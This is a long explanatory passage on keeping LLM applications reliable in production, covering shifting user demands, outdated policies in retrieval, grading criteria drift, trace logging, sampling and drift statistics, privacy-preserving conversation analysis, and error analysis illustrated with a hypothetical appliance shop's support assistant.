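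How well a prompt transfers to another model depends partly on the model it was tuned for. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as one model would tolerate, then tested the shortened prompts on other models. Prompts shortened for Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model, kept about 97% accuracy on average across five other models. Those shortened for Qwen-2.5-72b, the largest model in the study, transferred less well. A prompt trimmed for one model may therefore lack something another model needs. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that correcting a prompt one error at a time after moving it to a new model can overwrite important instructions.

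### Users change

On Lenny's Podcast, Reganti and Badam described bank underwriters who changed what they wanted from an application because it worked well. Months of successful policy look-ups gave the underwriters the confidence to ask it what earlier underwriters had done "for a case like this".

To an underwriter, this was another question to type into the same text box, but answering it required a different product. ZenML's *Building Production AI Products* (2026), a summary of the interview, explains that similarity might depend on the applicant's income or where they live, and that the application would have to find similar cases, analyse them and compare the decisions. The original system searched policies, which state what underwriters should do, and that may not be what they did. The bank would also have to decide whether past decisions should guide new ones at all.

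With a button interface, the underwriters would have seen that there was no button for past decisions. A text box doesn't show which requests the application can't handle, and the model may well write a fluent answer from whatever the search returns.

The resulting decline can be steep even if the application gets no worse at any task. Suppose it answers 95% of policy look-ups correctly but only 20% of questions about past cases. If those questions grow from none of the traffic to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 72.5% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20). The team would still measure 95% in its evals, because the reference dataset contains only look-ups. To stop giving the most enthusiastic users the worst answers, the team can either build the new capability or have the application decline such questions.

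Reganti and Badam did not name a bank or give error rates, so the case illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is. It is easy to believe, though, because, as Reganti told O'Reilly, people use ChatGPT very differently now than they did when it came out in November 2022.

### Facts and policies change

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June. Someone updates the returns page but forgets the delivery FAQ, which also mentions the 30-day period. A customer who bought a toaster three weeks ago asks whether it can go back. The assistant's search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question in meaning or wording. Both passages resemble it about equally, and an ordinary similarity score doesn't measure which one is still in force. If the FAQ ranks higher, the assistant will wrongly tell the customer that the toaster can go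 back.

Correcting the FAQ may not be enough. Many retrieval systems search a stored copy of the documents, so the old text stays in use until the copy is refreshed. The 30-day rule may also appear in the system prompt, either as an instruction or in an example reply. If the shop fine-tuned its model on support staff's old replies, the model may have learned the rule from thousands of them, and editing text won't remove it from the model.

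The shop also cannot delete the old policy. A customer who bought a kettle on 25 May may still have 30 days, because the earlier rule applied at the time of sale. The documents therefore need start and end dates for each rule, and the assistant needs the date of purchase.

Tools go out of date too. ZenML mentions companies that have both a "get_customer_data_v1" and a "get_customer_data_v2" function. Employees learn from colleagues which one to use, but an agent sees two plausible names. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) adds that an outside service may change the structure of the data it returns, and that developers often blame the model for the resulting errors.

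Automatic checks can easily miss stale knowledge. One common check, faithfulness, measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The toaster answer would pass because the FAQ does say 30 days. When Casey and colleagues compared a faithfulness score with human grading, the score passed about 75% of the wrong answers on their own test set and 90% on a public one. These estimates rest on few wrong answers, and the errors weren't necessarily due to old documents. Still, a check that compares an answer only with its source can't detect that the source is out of date.

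The reference dataset can also become outdated. If its expected answer about returns is still 30 days, the eval will fail an assistant that correctly answers 14. A team that trusts the score might then try to fix the assistant by restoring the old rule.

### Standards change

People can become less satisfied with an application even when the model, the questions and the facts stay the same. Willison suspected that many of the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 arose because the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had been there all along. People who grade an application's outputs also change their standards as they work, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* Graders need criteria to begin, but they work out what those criteria are by seeing and judging outputs.

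They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While these run, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those grades. A final report gives the share of bad outputs the checks caught and the share of good ones they wrongly failed.

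The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, although both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, each set caught only a third of the bad outputs. Letting a person choose the criteria helped in one of the two tests, and neither tool produced checks that a team could safely run unsupervised.

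Nine people who built LLM products for a living tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The sample task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items.

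Hashtags caused particular trouble. One participant didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a participant who was rethinking the hashtag rule. Another twice marked down an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average just below 4.

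Some of this was a lack of foresight, which a more careful specification might have prevented. Few people would think of a rule for "#Nike" before seeing one, but an experienced colleague could have warned them. Other criteria depend on the outputs. A sensible word limit, for instance, depends on how long the answers usually are and whether the longest ones ramble. "Most items must be proper nouns" is a judgement about how many exceptions are tolerable, which people find hard to make before they have seen the exceptions. A new model produces different outputs, so changing the model can also mean revising the criteria.

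Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the graders' criteria, and compare graders to judges, who keep refining the law as new cases arrive. Their study didn't test this argument. Participants had less than an hour and little chance to repeat the process, so the results can't establish whether criteria become steadier after a month. Early refinement of criteria does occur in working companies. At Verint, three assessors grading answers for the move away from Claude 3 Haiku had to agree on guidelines for marginal cases as they worked.

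### Learning and moving the goalposts

A team that is free to revise its criteria after seeing the results can make almost any application look successful. The change from "every item" to "most items" could be an example. If the list only suggests topics to a reader, a stray common noun does no harm and the first rule was too strict. But if the software publishes a short biography for every item, the looser rule excuses errors that the model kept making. The outputs prompted the revision in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't show whether the team corrected a bad rule or lowered its standard to fit the results. The team can judge the revision better by asking what the errors do to users, and whether it would have made the same change if that had lowered the score of the version it hoped to release.

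Some criteria should be much harder to revise than others. One participant in the EvalGen study distinguished failures that a team can tolerate from checks that "must absolutely pass". At the shop, whoever grades the replies could decide that a friendlier tone matters, but only the person responsible for refunds should be able to relax the rule against promising money.

The team can also keep numbered versions of its rubric, the written instructions for grading, and record what changed in each version, when, why and who approved it. Each grade is then labeled with the version of the rubric that produced it. Shankar and colleagues suggest that team members could review a new check much as programmers review a change to shared code. They also recommend regrading after the rubric is revised.

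Suppose the May version of the assistant gave 184 acceptable replies out of 200, or 92%. The team notices that many of the replies offer to repair a kettle without saying who pays the postage, so it adds postage to the rubric. The June version scores 86% under the new rubric. When the team regrades the stored May replies, only 75% meet the new standard. The assistant has therefore improved by 11 points, and the score fell from 92% to 86% only because the grading became stricter.

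Regrading would also reveal if a score had risen because the team had dropped a requirement, since the scores for the May replies would rise too. Regrading cannot show whether dropping the requirement was right, which still depends on the recorded reason. It need not take much work, since the team only has to check the postage criterion on stored replies. Graders who don't know which version produced a reply will find it harder to favour the new one.

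When a policy changes, the team should grade each reply that depends on it by the rule in force on the day of the reply. A reply from May that promised a 30-day return was correct in May, and failing it under June's 14-day rule would make the old version of the application look worse than it was. Alternatively, the team can give both versions the current documents and rerun them on the same policy questions.

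## Monitoring the application in use

The shop can regrade its May replies only if it kept them. To explain a bad reply, the shop also needs a record of everything used to generate it.

### What a trace has to contain

The messages, retrieved passages and tool calls in a trace may not be enough to explain a failure. If the outdated delivery FAQ wasn't the source of the 30 days offered to the customer with the three-week-old toaster, a developer also needs to know which versions of the system prompt and the model produced the reply. The trace should also record what the customer did next, since that may be the first sign that the reply was wrong.

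OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, lists standard fields for such traces in *Gen AI*. One field records the model that the application requested and another records the model that answered, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". A team that logs both can notice when a general name starts pointing to a new snapshot. The list has a field for the prompt's name but none for its version number or the user's next action, so the shop would have to add both.

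The standard's minimum for retrieved documents is an identifier and a relevance score, which may be too little. Storing the passage itself is safer. If the shop stores only the identifier and someone later corrects the FAQ, the developer will follow the identifier to the corrected text and find nothing wrong.

Agents need longer records. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a useful trace also records which agent acted, the timing and status of each step, and the decisions of guardrails (checks that block forbidden inputs or actions). Runs in that study typically had tens to a few hundred recorded steps.

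Even a long trace can leave out why the assistant acted as it did. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs and outputs but less often the agent's reasoning or permissions. The shop's log might show a £60 refund without showing why the assistant chose it or whether anyone had authorised refunds of that size. Some tools use a language model to infer the missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but the inference could be wrong.

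*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that few trace formats connect an agent's steps to the changes they cause in other systems. For example, the refund tool may return "accepted", but the payment may fail an hour later. Unless someone links the payment record to the trace, the trace will look like a success.

### Why latency and error rates miss wrong answers

Engineers usually monitor a running service with a dashboard that shows latency (how long replies take), error rate and availability. The error rate is the share of requests that the software failed to process, for example because it crashed or timed out. The reply about the toaster arrived in two seconds with a success code, so the dashboard counts it as a success.

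*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) calls such cases silent failures. The system stays available and returns technically valid responses, but their quality declines. A fault can even improve the metrics on the dashboard. If a bad edit to the prompt stops the assistant from looking up orders, it will reply faster and trigger fewer tool errors, but it will guess purchase dates.

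The shop still needs these measurements, since customers can't use an assistant that times out. The measurements also reveal some faults in behaviour, such as an agent that calls the same tool over and over.

### Signals from users and staff

Most evidence of wrong answers comes from what users do after reading them. Ratings and complaints are explicit signals because users intend them as feedback. The team has to interpret implicit signals, such as a rephrased question.

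| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Strong annoyance, tied to one reply | Most users never rate; a pleasing wrong answer may get a thumbs-up |
| Rephrased question | The first answer was off the point | Users who give up at once; some are just asking a follow-up |
| Abandoned session | Frustration or a dead end | Looks the same as a customer who got the answer and left |
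| Edits to a draft | The exact words that staff corrected | Errors that staff overlook; many edits only change the tone |
| Escalation to a person | Requests that the application can't handle | Some customers always want a person; others can't find the button |
| Complaint | Serious harm, often with details | Arrives late, and most people don't complain |
| Business outcome, such as repeat orders | Whether the application helps the shop | Slow, and prices and seasons affect it too |
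| Automated score | Some kinds of error, across all traffic | Errors that the scoring method can't detect |

Reganti told O'Reilly that her team logs whether users swear at a product. She also tracks the length of conversations. If a chatbot's conversations normally last ten turns, one that lasts two may mean the customer lost interest, and one that lasts twenty may mean the customer is annoyed. Either could have an innocent explanation, so developers should read an unusually short or long conversation before counting it as a failure.

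She added that people rarely give ratings unless something has annoyed them, which makes ratings a poor measure of how often the application fails. Suppose 1,000 customers use the assistant and it serves 900 of them well. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop will receive 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. More than half the ratings would be negative, though only a tenth of the customers had a bad experience. If the shop made the rating button more prominent, the proportion of negative ratings could change even if the answers stayed the same.

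Users can also rate a reply before they find out it is wrong. The toaster customer may well give a thumbs-up after reading that the shop will take the toaster back, then complain by email a week later when the warehouse refuses the return. To connect the complaint with the faulty reply, the shop needs something that appears in both records, such as an order number.

### Choosing which conversations to read

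No team can read every conversation, so Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend reading a random sample along with the conversations that these signals flag. A small random sample can miss rare problems, and an extreme value, such as a very slow reply, may have nothing to do with quality. Teams can also group similar traces and read a few from each group, but the results depend on how the software groups them.

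Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month and fails in 390 of them, or 3.9%. Signals such as rephrasing and escalation flag 500 conversations, of which 200 are failures. The other 190 failures are among the 9,500 unflagged conversations. The team doesn't know any of these failure counts and has time to read 200 conversations.

| How the team picks 200 conversations | Failures it can expect to find | Share of the sample that failed |
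|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 8 | 4% |
| At random from the flagged 500 | 80 | 40% |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | 42 | 21% |

The second sample is the best for collecting failures, but its 40% failure rate is ten times the true rate. It includes only flagged conversations, so the overall rate can't be calculated from it.

With the third sample, the team can recover the rate by reweighting, which means counting each group according to its share of the traffic. Flagged conversations make up 5% of the total and failed 40% of the time in the sample. Unflagged ones make up 95% and failed 2% of the time. The estimate is

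0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

The mixed sample therefore yields five times as many failures as the random one. In this case the two estimates are equally precise, each with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the mixed sample's uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where one more failure would raise the estimate by almost a percentage point, compared with only 0.05 points in the flagged group.

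*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* suggests a full review every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 traces a week in between, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations. This schedule is sensible for spotting new problems, but it can't track a failure rate. If 3.9% of traces fail, a random batch of 20 has a 45% chance of containing no failures.

### Drift

Teams can also compare all of this week's traffic with traffic from an earlier period. For example, a language model could assign every conversation to one of four topics, and the team could check whether the mix of topics has changed. Statisticians call such a change drift.

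| Topic | Baseline | This week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Returns | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Faulty goods | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Other | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The total variation distance summarises the change in one number. If *p*ᵢ is the baseline share of topic *i* and *q*ᵢ is this week's share, then

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| = ½ (0.10 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15.

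The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no topics in common. Here, 15% of the conversations would have to switch topic to restore the old mix.

A common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reacts more strongly to a topic that barely existed before. It is 0.16 for these figures. Some tools report its square, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.026, so a team can't use the same alarm threshold for both.

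Chance alone produces some total variation distance between periods, even when nothing has changed. If the shop classified only 100 conversations from each period, the distance would average about 0.09. With 2,500 from each, it would average about 0.02, and 0.15 would be a clear change. That change could still come from the model that assigns the topics, because an update by its supplier may shift the measured mix of topics even when customers ask the same questions.

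A real shift isn't necessarily a fault. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses both measures to compare a model's answers under different conditions, and notes that a distance doesn't show whether a change is desirable. If customers ask more questions about faulty goods, the shop may have sold a bad batch of kettles, and the assistant may be handling every question correctly.

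Answers can also become wrong without the drift measure rising. When the returns period fell to 14 days on 1 June, customers kept asking the same questions and the assistant kept answering "30 days". The mix of topics and answers stayed the same, so the drift measure stayed near zero. A shift is a good reason to read more conversations on the topic that grew, but the random sample should continue even when there is no shift.

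### A review of monitoring practice

Naveed and colleagues published the broadest survey of this work in November 2026. They call it a multivocal review because it covers both academic papers and "gray" literature, such as preprints and companies' websites. It deals with machine learning in general, but 50 of its 94 sources cover generative AI. Two of the researchers screened 7,186 search results down to 60 sources, and the team found the other 34 by following citations. Of the 94, 37 are academic and 57 are gray, including 39 websites for monitoring tools.

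The most commonly reported challenge, in 31 sources, was tracing a problem to its cause when many components interact. Gaps in organisation and skills came next (30 sources), followed by trade-offs such as coverage against cost (19). The toaster error involves the first two challenges, because it could have come from the FAQ, the search or the prompt, and the person who can correct the FAQ may never see the assistant's traces.

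These counts measure how often sources mention a problem, not how much harm it does. They also depend on the type of source. The 39 tool websites mention an average of 1.6 challenges each, while the eight interview studies average 5.5. Interviewers ask about difficulties, and vendors have little reason to list the ones their product doesn't solve.

The available methods match the reported problems poorly. Eighteen sources offer ways to measure drift, though only nine report it as a challenge. Thirty report gaps in organisation and skills, but only ten sources address them. The evidence that monitoring methods work is also thin. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine include a test in live use. The shop should therefore try any monitoring tool on failures it already knows about before relying on the tool.

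### Monitoring by capability

When an organisation has many LLM applications, each may produce too few failures for anyone to see a pattern. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals pool the evidence by capability, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that rely on the same model.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals inherited their current approach to monitoring from older systems. A model that predicts sepsis learns from one hospital's past patients, so its accuracy falls as the patients change, and it makes sense to monitor for that decline. A general language model was not trained on that hospital's patients in particular. They therefore see no reason to assume that its accuracy will inevitably decline too, though they expect it to behave differently, and not always predictably, from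 one group of patients to another.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and produce discharge instructions. Staff report missing information in all three, but too rarely to cause alarm. After combining the reports, the hospital finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the inputs for all three tasks.

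Pooling reports across tasks makes an increase easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks normally produces five reports a week, and this week each produces nine. If reports arrive independently, a single task would reach nine or more by chance in about 7% of weeks, so the increase in any one task is easy to dismiss. A combined total of 27 or more, against an expected 15, would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of weeks.

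Pooling can also hide a fault that affects one task. If only the discharge instructions got worse and their weekly reports rose from five to ten, a count that high would have a 3% probability of occurring by chance. The combined total would rise from 15 to 20, which happens by chance about one week in eight. The hospital would need to look at both counts. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They also note that nobody has a complete list of capabilities and that staff may use private prompts they never report. Their paper proposes the method but does not report a trial of it.

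### Summaries that protect privacy

Customers mention addresses, illnesses and family troubles in their messages, and OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields in a trace are likely to contain sensitive information. Some companies have therefore looked for ways to learn from conversations without anyone reading them.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "asks about returning an appliance". Software groups similar descriptions, and another model gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts see only the groups and their sizes.

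Four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and its summary of each group. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a final model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. The published results exclude business customers, so the shop would have to build something similar for its own traces to learn about its assistant.

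Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of the system and invented medical chats to show that layered protections like Clio's can leak private details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and restricted access.

*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative built on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. A number called ε limits how much the probabilities can differ. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method at Google to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They kept ε to 0.04 or below, so including any one conversation could change the probability of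 a given result by at most about 4%. The guarantee holds even if the language model fails to remove a name.

Anthropic (2026) renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic again left out business customers. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Outside auditors failed to identify any user, though Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors didn't consider a sufficiently capable attacker.

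The pilot's results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, so they first tried the questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check Claude's answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because the rule that protects users also stops researchers from opening a conversation to check Claude's classification.

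## Error analysis: finding out what goes wrong and why

Monitoring gives the shop a set of conversations to read, some chosen at random and others flagged by a signal. In error analysis, the shop reads them and lists the problems it finds, with a count of each. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, and Shreya Shankar, who led the study of criteria drift, have taught one version of this method to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

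### Notes first, categories later

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a representative set of traces. Someone who knows the work reads them and writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong, such as "told her 30 days, it's 14 now". Initially, the reader notes only the first failure in a long trace, because later ones often follow from it. The reader then groups similar notes into failure types, counts each type, and keeps reading until new traces no longer add or change types.

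The person reading the traces starts without a rubric. According to Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a longer collection of their advice, people checking items on a list can overlook problems outside it, and criteria drift would change the list anyway. Husain and Shankar also want the reader to note problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when the assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link. The reader looks for causes later, since investigating each failure on the spot would mean reading far fewer traces.

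Husain and Shankar prefer a single reader, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". At the shop this might be the head of customer support. Organisations that need several readers should check how well they agree, and raw agreement is a poor measure of that. Two people who each fail 10% of traces at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

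If the two readers agreed on 85% of traces, kappa would be only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Free-form notes may help people agree. *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis*, by Atla, a company that sells evaluation tools, describes a test on about 50 failed runs from a benchmark for agents. Experts agreed more when they criticised each faulty step in their own words than when they chose from a fixed list of error types.

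The method comes from qualitative research, where "coding" means attaching labels to passages of text. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory in the 1960s while studying how hospitals treated dying patients. They wanted to build a theory from interviews and field notes instead of testing an existing one. Grounded theorists call the first round of labelling "open coding" and the point at which more data adds nothing new "theoretical saturation". Axial coding, which Strauss added later, relates the categories to one another, for instance as conditions and consequences. Husain and Shankar use "axial coding" more loosely to mean sorting notes into groups.

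Counting matters more to the shop than to a sociologist, so the choice of traces matters more too. Husain and Shankar now recommend a varied pool of about 100 traces, which a coding agent can help select. Such a pool is good for discovering failures, but to learn how common each one is, the team still needs to reweight the traces or take a random sample, as it does with flagged conversations.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes error analysis at Nurture Boss, whose assistant deals with people looking for apartments. The team put one conversation in each row of a spreadsheet, wrote notes, had a language model propose failure types and then counted them. Awkward conversation flow, failure to pass people to a human, and rescheduling made up over 60% of the problems. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when users wrote phrases like "two weeks from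 now". After the team built tests for this, the assistant's success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain gives no sample size for either rate, and the second is probably inflated because the tests were built around known failures, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

A team could start from a published list of failure types instead. Vinay lists fifteen, including hallucination, lost context and conflicting instructions. Such a list can remind a team to look for certain failures, but a category as general as "conflicting instructions" would not have led Nurture Boss to the problem with the phrase "two weeks from now".

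### A hundred support conversations

Suppose the head of support reads 100 randomly chosen conversations and finds a failure in 38. All the numbers here are invented, including the costs, which cover staff time, lost customers and compensation.

| Failure type | Conversations | Cost of each | Cost per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number the customer already gave | 14 | £1 | £14 |
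| States the wrong policy | 8 | £15 | £120 |
| Ignores a request for a human | 7 | £5 | £35 |
| Gives instructions for a different product | 5 | £10 | £50 |
| Promises a refund the shop doesn't owe | 3 | £60 | £180 |
| Overlooks a report of an electric shock | 1 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

A team that dealt with these failures in order of frequency would leave the electric shock until last, even though this rarest failure does the most total harm and the most common one does the least.

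Multiplying frequency by harm only works if the harm scale is proportional, so that twice the score means twice the harm. If the shop scored harm from 1 to 5 instead, the electric shock could score at most five times as high as the repeated question, even though it is two thousand times worse. The repeated question would get 14 × 1 = 14 and the shock 1 × 5 = 5, which would put the shock back at the bottom of the list.

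One case in 100 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the £2,000 could be anywhere from £50 to £11,000. The shop shouldn't wait for a better estimate before acting on this failure. It can search its other conversations for words like "shock" and "burning" to find more cases. For the less serious types, the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Unwarranted refunds (three cases) and wrong policies (eight) could easily swap places in the next sample.

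In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise reading at least 100 traces and continuing for as long as new ones are informative. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate that makes this more exact. The chance that the next trace reveals a new type of error is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of traces read. Here, one type appeared once in 100 traces, so the estimate is 1%. If the head of support had made a separate type for each of the five products with wrong instructions, six types would have appeared once and the estimate would be 6%. The decision to stop reading therefore depends partly on how finely the reader sorts errors into types.

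### Finding the step that failed

A failure type describes what the customer experienced. The team still has to find out which part of the application caused it.

In one of the eight wrong-policy conversations, a customer writes that a kettle stopped working after five weeks. The first step goes wrong, much as in Reganti and Badam's refund example. The assistant sorts the request by topic and files it under returns instead of faulty goods. The search then finds the 14-day rule, so the model replies that the returns period is over. A faithfulness check would pass this reply, but the customer should have got a repair.

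The mistake shows up in the reply, so a developer might well rewrite the instructions for writing replies, but that wouldn't fix it. Vinay notes that people frequently misdiagnose a misunderstanding of the request as bad reasoning.

*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, another of Husain and Shankar's guides, recommends a table called a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last step that worked and each column is the first step that failed. In its example, one transition, from writing a database query to running it, accounts for 12 failures, and another accounts for only 2. The shop's 38 failures might look like this:

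| Last good step | Topic sorting failed | Search failed | Order look-up failed | Reply failed | Handover failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message received | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| Topic sorting | – | 3 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Order look-up | – | 5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Search | – | – | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the failures were sorting errors. Five of these led the assistant to state the wrong policy. In the sixth, it filed a message about an electric shock under "delivery" because the customer also mentioned a late parcel. The other three wrong-policy replies happened because the search returned the old delivery FAQ. The category "States the wrong policy" therefore covers two faults that need different fixes.

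The rows also help. Five of the eight search failures followed an order look-up, and all five involved instructions for the wrong product, which suggests that the assistant takes the wrong product name from the order. If every conversation went through the same steps in the same order, a plain count of failed steps would be enough.

These are failure counts, not failure rates. If only nine customers asked for a human, handover failed seven times out of nine, making it the least reliable step in the application even though another step failed twice as many times.

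*How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* argues that fixing early steps has more impact because errors cascade. That is often right, but a table of first failures can exaggerate the benefit. Once the assistant sorts the kettle message correctly, the search might still fetch an outdated document, which nobody recorded as a fault because the conversation had already gone wrong. The first mistake may also be harmless if the assistant recovers from it. To check, a developer can correct the suspected step in a stored trace and rerun the later steps several times. If the replies are then correct, that step caused the failure.

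Sometimes no individual step has failed. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* describes workflows in which every step performs well but the whole does worse than a person would, perhaps because the sequence of steps is too rigid.

### Results that nobody can act on

Many teams have trouble turning evaluation results into product improvements. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products, at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Of the 19, 17 had this problem (*Results-Actionability Gap*, April 2026).

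Some results were too vague. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed, and her comment didn't tell them whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the whole flow of the conversation. (Her reaction is also an argument against relying on one benevolent dictator, who may share the developers' blind spots.)

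Other results were precise but impossible to trace to a cause. A designer of a local government product said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if you don't know what produced it. A data scientist said the problem lay in a combination of six components, so they had to write a whole new set of tests to look for the root cause. Another asked which dials to change.

A researcher at a large company said colleagues settled on groundedness, another name for faithfulness, as their measure because they objected to it least. Nobody would say what they would do about a score of 0.5, or whether a bad enough score would make them withdraw the product. One participant said that when teams find problems late in development, they often release the product anyway and never return to the problems.

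Some participants had found ways around this. One listed the outcomes the product had to avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so they could tell from a failed test what had broken. Another picked only measures they could act to improve. Some teams added a menu of likely complaints to the thumbs-down button. The maker of an educational product asked a language model for specific examples of weak passages instead of a score, and made the final judgement themselves.

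Participants reported these individual practices, but van der Maden and colleagues did not measure whether they led to better products. The requirement-based approach also conflicts with Husain and Shankar's general advice to write tests only for failures the team has seen, since nobody can predict most of what an LLM will get wrong. They allow an exception for firm rules. The shop could reasonably do both by testing for electric shocks from the first day and adding tests for everything else once the reading has turned up failures.

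Error analysis deals with the vagueness quite well, because a developer can open the conversations behind every count. It helps less with tracing causes. Readers who set causes aside while taking notes have to come back to them later. A team that stops at the table of failure types will know little more about why the failures happen than the people with a groundedness score of 0.5.

### How much a language model can do

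Husain and Shankar report spending 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, which makes automating it appealing. In *Build your first eval in Claude Code with LangWatch (step by step)*, Draisma argues that starting with human-led error analysis made sense when models were weak but is less necessary now, because a capable model can write a usable first eval. Draisma's guide promotes LangWatch's tools, and Husain and Shankar sell a course on doing the work by hand.

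The clearest accuracy figures are for attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the step that caused a failure from transcripts of failed runs by groups of agents. On short runs, averaging nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the right step 52% of the time. On long runs, averaging 29 steps, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 39% of the time. Random guessing would score very roughly 11% on the short runs and 3% on the long ones.

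Models were better at naming the agent responsible. Claude Opus 5 did so in 67% of the short runs and 82% of the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same pattern across all the methods it compared. This accuracy may be good enough for a first guess at whether sorting or search caused the failure, but not for filling in the table unchecked.

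The percentages for long runs are consistent with a sample of only 28. If that is the sample size, 39% is 11 runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 59%. The failures also come from older agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes what appears to be the same collection, 184 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o. Models stronger than any in the test now exist and may attribute failures better, but the agents that the shop builds on them will also fail in subtler ways.

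Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers. Qwen 7B named the right step in 11 to 14% of short runs, depending on the prompt. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified the right step in 48% of them. An intervention that strengthened the link between this information and the model's output raised the share of correct answers to 30%. The shop can't use either technique on a rented model, because both require access to the model's internals.

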